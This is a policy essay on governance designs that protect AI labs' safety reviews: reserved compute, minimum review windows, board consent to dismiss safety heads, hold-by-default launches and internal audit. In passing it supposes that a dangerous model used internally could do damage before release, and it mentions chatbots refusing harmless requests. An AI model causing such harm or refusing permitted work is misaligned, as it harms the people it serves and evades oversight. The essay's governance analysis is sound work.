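In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. Labs would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

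The wait would cover a lab's internal use of a model before release, which launch reviews miss. A lab can use a model to write code and run experiments long before any customer sees it, so a dangerous model could do damage months before its release. Reviewers would have about 43 working days in a 60-day wait and about 64 in a 90-day wait, two to three times the period in the Code's example. The lab could keep using its older models for research in the meantime.

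But a waiting period does not guarantee a proper review. If reviewers had no compute for the first 50 days of a 60-day wait, they would have only ten days to test the model. A lab that decides for itself when a model is "much stronger" could also divide one large improvement into several small ones. Evaluators inside the lab could watch for both problems, provided the lab did not control their pay or what they could publish.

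A law would also address Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, which was that its least careful competitors would determine how fast AI development moves. The proposals are not yet law, so companies that want stronger protection now have to design it themselves.

### Reserving compute for safety

A lab could reserve part of its compute for safety work so that line management can't take it back. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was ambiguous, which shows that such a commitment has to specify how much compute is reserved, over what period and who controls it.

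Release reviewers need a lot of compute for short periods, so a permanent reserve would be wasteful. Suppose a lab has four major releases a year, and each review needs 10 percent of its chips for four weeks. A permanent reserve would be idle for 36 weeks of the year. The lab could instead let researchers use those chips between reviews if the safety head can take the chips back with a day's notice. Averaged over the year, the reviews would use about 3 percent of the lab's compute.

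One objection is that managers would relabel ordinary work as safety. A lab that promises 10 percent and spends 4 percent could make up the difference by counting product filters, or work to stop its chatbot refusing harmless requests. Auditors could argue about such cases without settling them, because much of this work does make models safer. They can more easily check who controls the compute. If only the safety head can decide which jobs run on the reserved chips, managers gain nothing by relabeling other jobs. This fails if the safety head reports to a manager who wants those chips, so the safety head also needs an independent reporting line.

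Executives may also object that they need to be free to allocate scarce compute, because an outage, a rival's launch or a promising experiment could change what the company needs within days. But under this design, they could still change the size of the reserve each year with the board's consent. They would lose only the power to take chips away during a review, when they have the strongest motive to do it.

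The objection is more serious for long-term research such as Superalignment's, because nobody knows in advance how much compute the work should get. A lab could guarantee the team a smaller amount every quarter and let it argue for more.

### A minimum review window

A lab could also guarantee its reviewers a minimum period, such as the Code's 20 business days. The period should start when they have a near-final model, full access and the promised compute. Otherwise, a manager could start the period by handing over a version that barely works. If developers retrain the model during the review, the reviewers should repeat any tests that the retraining could affect.

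Most models will have no serious fault, so much of the delay will protect nobody. Suppose 20 of every 100 models have a serious fault, a short window reveals half of those faults, and three more weeks would reveal 95 percent. The extra time reveals nine more faults and adds 300 weeks of delay across the 100 models, or about 33 weeks per extra fault found. That is too long if the typical fault is an occasional rude answer, but worthwhile if one of the nine would help somebody build a weapon.

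The lab can reduce the delay by using the long window only where the risk is greatest. If 25 of the 100 models are much more capable than any before them, and those 25 have 15 of the 20 faults, giving each of them the extra three weeks would reveal about seven more faults and add 75 weeks of delay, or about 11 weeks per fault. The Code has a similar exception, which lets a company skip outside testing for a model that is as safe as one it has already assessed. Customers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so they miss only the improvement.

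A minimum review period can turn into a deadline. FDA approvals bunched around the agency's deadlines, and managers at a lab could likewise plan every launch for the twenty-first day and treat any longer review as a failure. The safety head should therefore be able to extend the review once, perhaps by ten days, by giving the board written reasons.

### Board consent to dismiss the safety head

An AI lab could adopt the Basel model with few changes. The chief executive would need a board committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the safety head, and the same committee would approve the head's pay and budget. The lab would announce any dismissal.

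The rule controls only who can dismiss the safety head, so reviewers could still work beside the researchers every day. That could address critics' concern that an independent safety head would lose contact with developers. The critics worry that developers might treat someone protected by the board as an inspector and stop mentioning odd results.

Some banks move staff between trading and risk jobs so that each side understands the other. The Basel principles allow this, but risk managers should not oversee work they used to run. Under the same rule at an AI lab, a researcher who had trained a model could join the safety team but could not review that model.

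A company can also weaken a safety head without dismissing anyone. It can cut the job's duties, leave an interim head in place for months or move the best staff elsewhere. The Basel principles require board approval for "other changes" to the risk officer's position, and a lab's rule would need to be at least as broad. The rule could also limit how long the post may be vacant or filled by an interim head.

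A rule that covers only the head of the safety function would not have helped the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026. Directors cannot approve every dismissal, but a rule could require the company to notify the committee whenever a safety reviewer leaves and to let a committee member interview that person alone. If the departures formed a pattern, the committee would then hear about it from the people who left as well as from their managers.

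Some safety heads will be incompetent or unreasonable, and the company must be able to replace them. It still can if board consent is required, since directors who agree can act within a day. The requirement mainly protects against a dismissal that the chief executive would find hard to justify to the board. If the directors approve whatever the chief executive proposes, the public announcement of the dismissal may be the only protection left.

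### Hold as the default outcome

A hold rule would block a launch until the safety review was finished, so managers who under-resourced their reviewers would delay the launch rather than speed it up. The rule needs a list of required tests, written before the results are known, and a person outside line management to confirm that the reviewers have finished them. That person would certify only that the review was complete, without endorsing the launch. This would leave the safety head free to criticise the model later. Banks protect the same freedom when they give a risk officer only a veto.

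Executives could reasonably fear that reviewers would delay a launch indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more tests. OpenAI's framework addresses this by letting leadership decide without its advisory group, but this also lets managers benefit from a review they failed to support.

A better rule would make the time limit depend on the resources. Suppose reviewers have 20 working days, and each day counts in proportion to the share of the promised compute they receive. With all of it, they must finish in 20 days or the decision goes to the board committee. With 40 percent, each day counts as 0.4 of a day, so the launch waits 50 days. Managers can shorten the wait by supplying the compute, and reviewers can't extend it by stalling. The same calculation could use the number of staff.

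A hold could also do harm if it stopped an urgent repair, so the rule should exempt a return to an earlier model and changes that only remove abilities. For other emergencies, a committee member could approve a launch within 48 hours and record the reasons. Managers might try to avoid the rule by calling a launch a preview, so it should apply whenever more than a set number of outsiders get access, whatever the launch is called.

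If a lab adopts only one of the four designs, this version of the hold rule is probably the best choice, because it gives managers a reason to provide the other resources without being forced. The rule would still be easy to undermine if managers could dismiss the person who certifies the review, so the lab should add board consent next.

### Checking whether a company keeps its own rules

Jonas Schuett, who researches the governance of AI companies, proposed internal audit as a way to check such rules (*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, 2023). Internal auditors assess whether a company's risk management works. They are independent of senior management and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett argued that they could identify ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers.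 He presented internal audit as an obvious first step borrowed from other industries, and accepted that it might not be enough.

Internal audit suits the four designs well, because an auditor could check most of them even if they couldn't judge whether a model is dangerous. The auditor would need to know when reviewers got the model, how much compute they requested and received, how many people worked on the review, and who set their pay, all of which should be in company records.

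But an audit only helps if somebody acts on it. Credit Suisse's internal auditors counted more than a thousand open breaches of client limits in October 2020, five months before the Archegos loss. A lab could make breaking its internal rules a violation of California law by including them in the framework it publishes under SB 53.

| Rule or design | What it protects | Who checks | What follows a breach |
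|---|---|---|---|
| Basel principles | Budget, staff and reporting line, with a hold if risk processes are inadequate | National bank supervisors | Forced changes or sanctions, depending on national law |
| EU Code of Practice | Compute, money, staff, reporting line and time, mostly without fixed amounts | The EU's AI Office | If the company has also broken the AI Act, fines, restrictions or a recall |
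| SB 53 | Whatever the company promises in its framework, and staff who report dangers | California's attorney general, and courts when whistleblowers sue | Up to $1 million per violation, or an injunction for a whistleblower |
| White House Accord | The existence of a safety team, but no set resources | An auditor the company hires, and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| Amodei's proposals | Time before a much stronger model helps build the next | Evaluators inside the lab, and the government | The government could block risky training, if the proposals became law |
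| Reserved compute | Compute | Internal audit, using records of jobs on the chips | A report to the board |
| Minimum review window | Time | Internal audit, using dates of access | The launch waits |
| Board consent | Reporting line, and the safety head's pay and budget | The board committee | The dismissal does not take effect |
| Hold by default | Time, and indirectly compute and staff | Whoever certifies the review, and internal audit | The board committee investigates and can withdraw the model |
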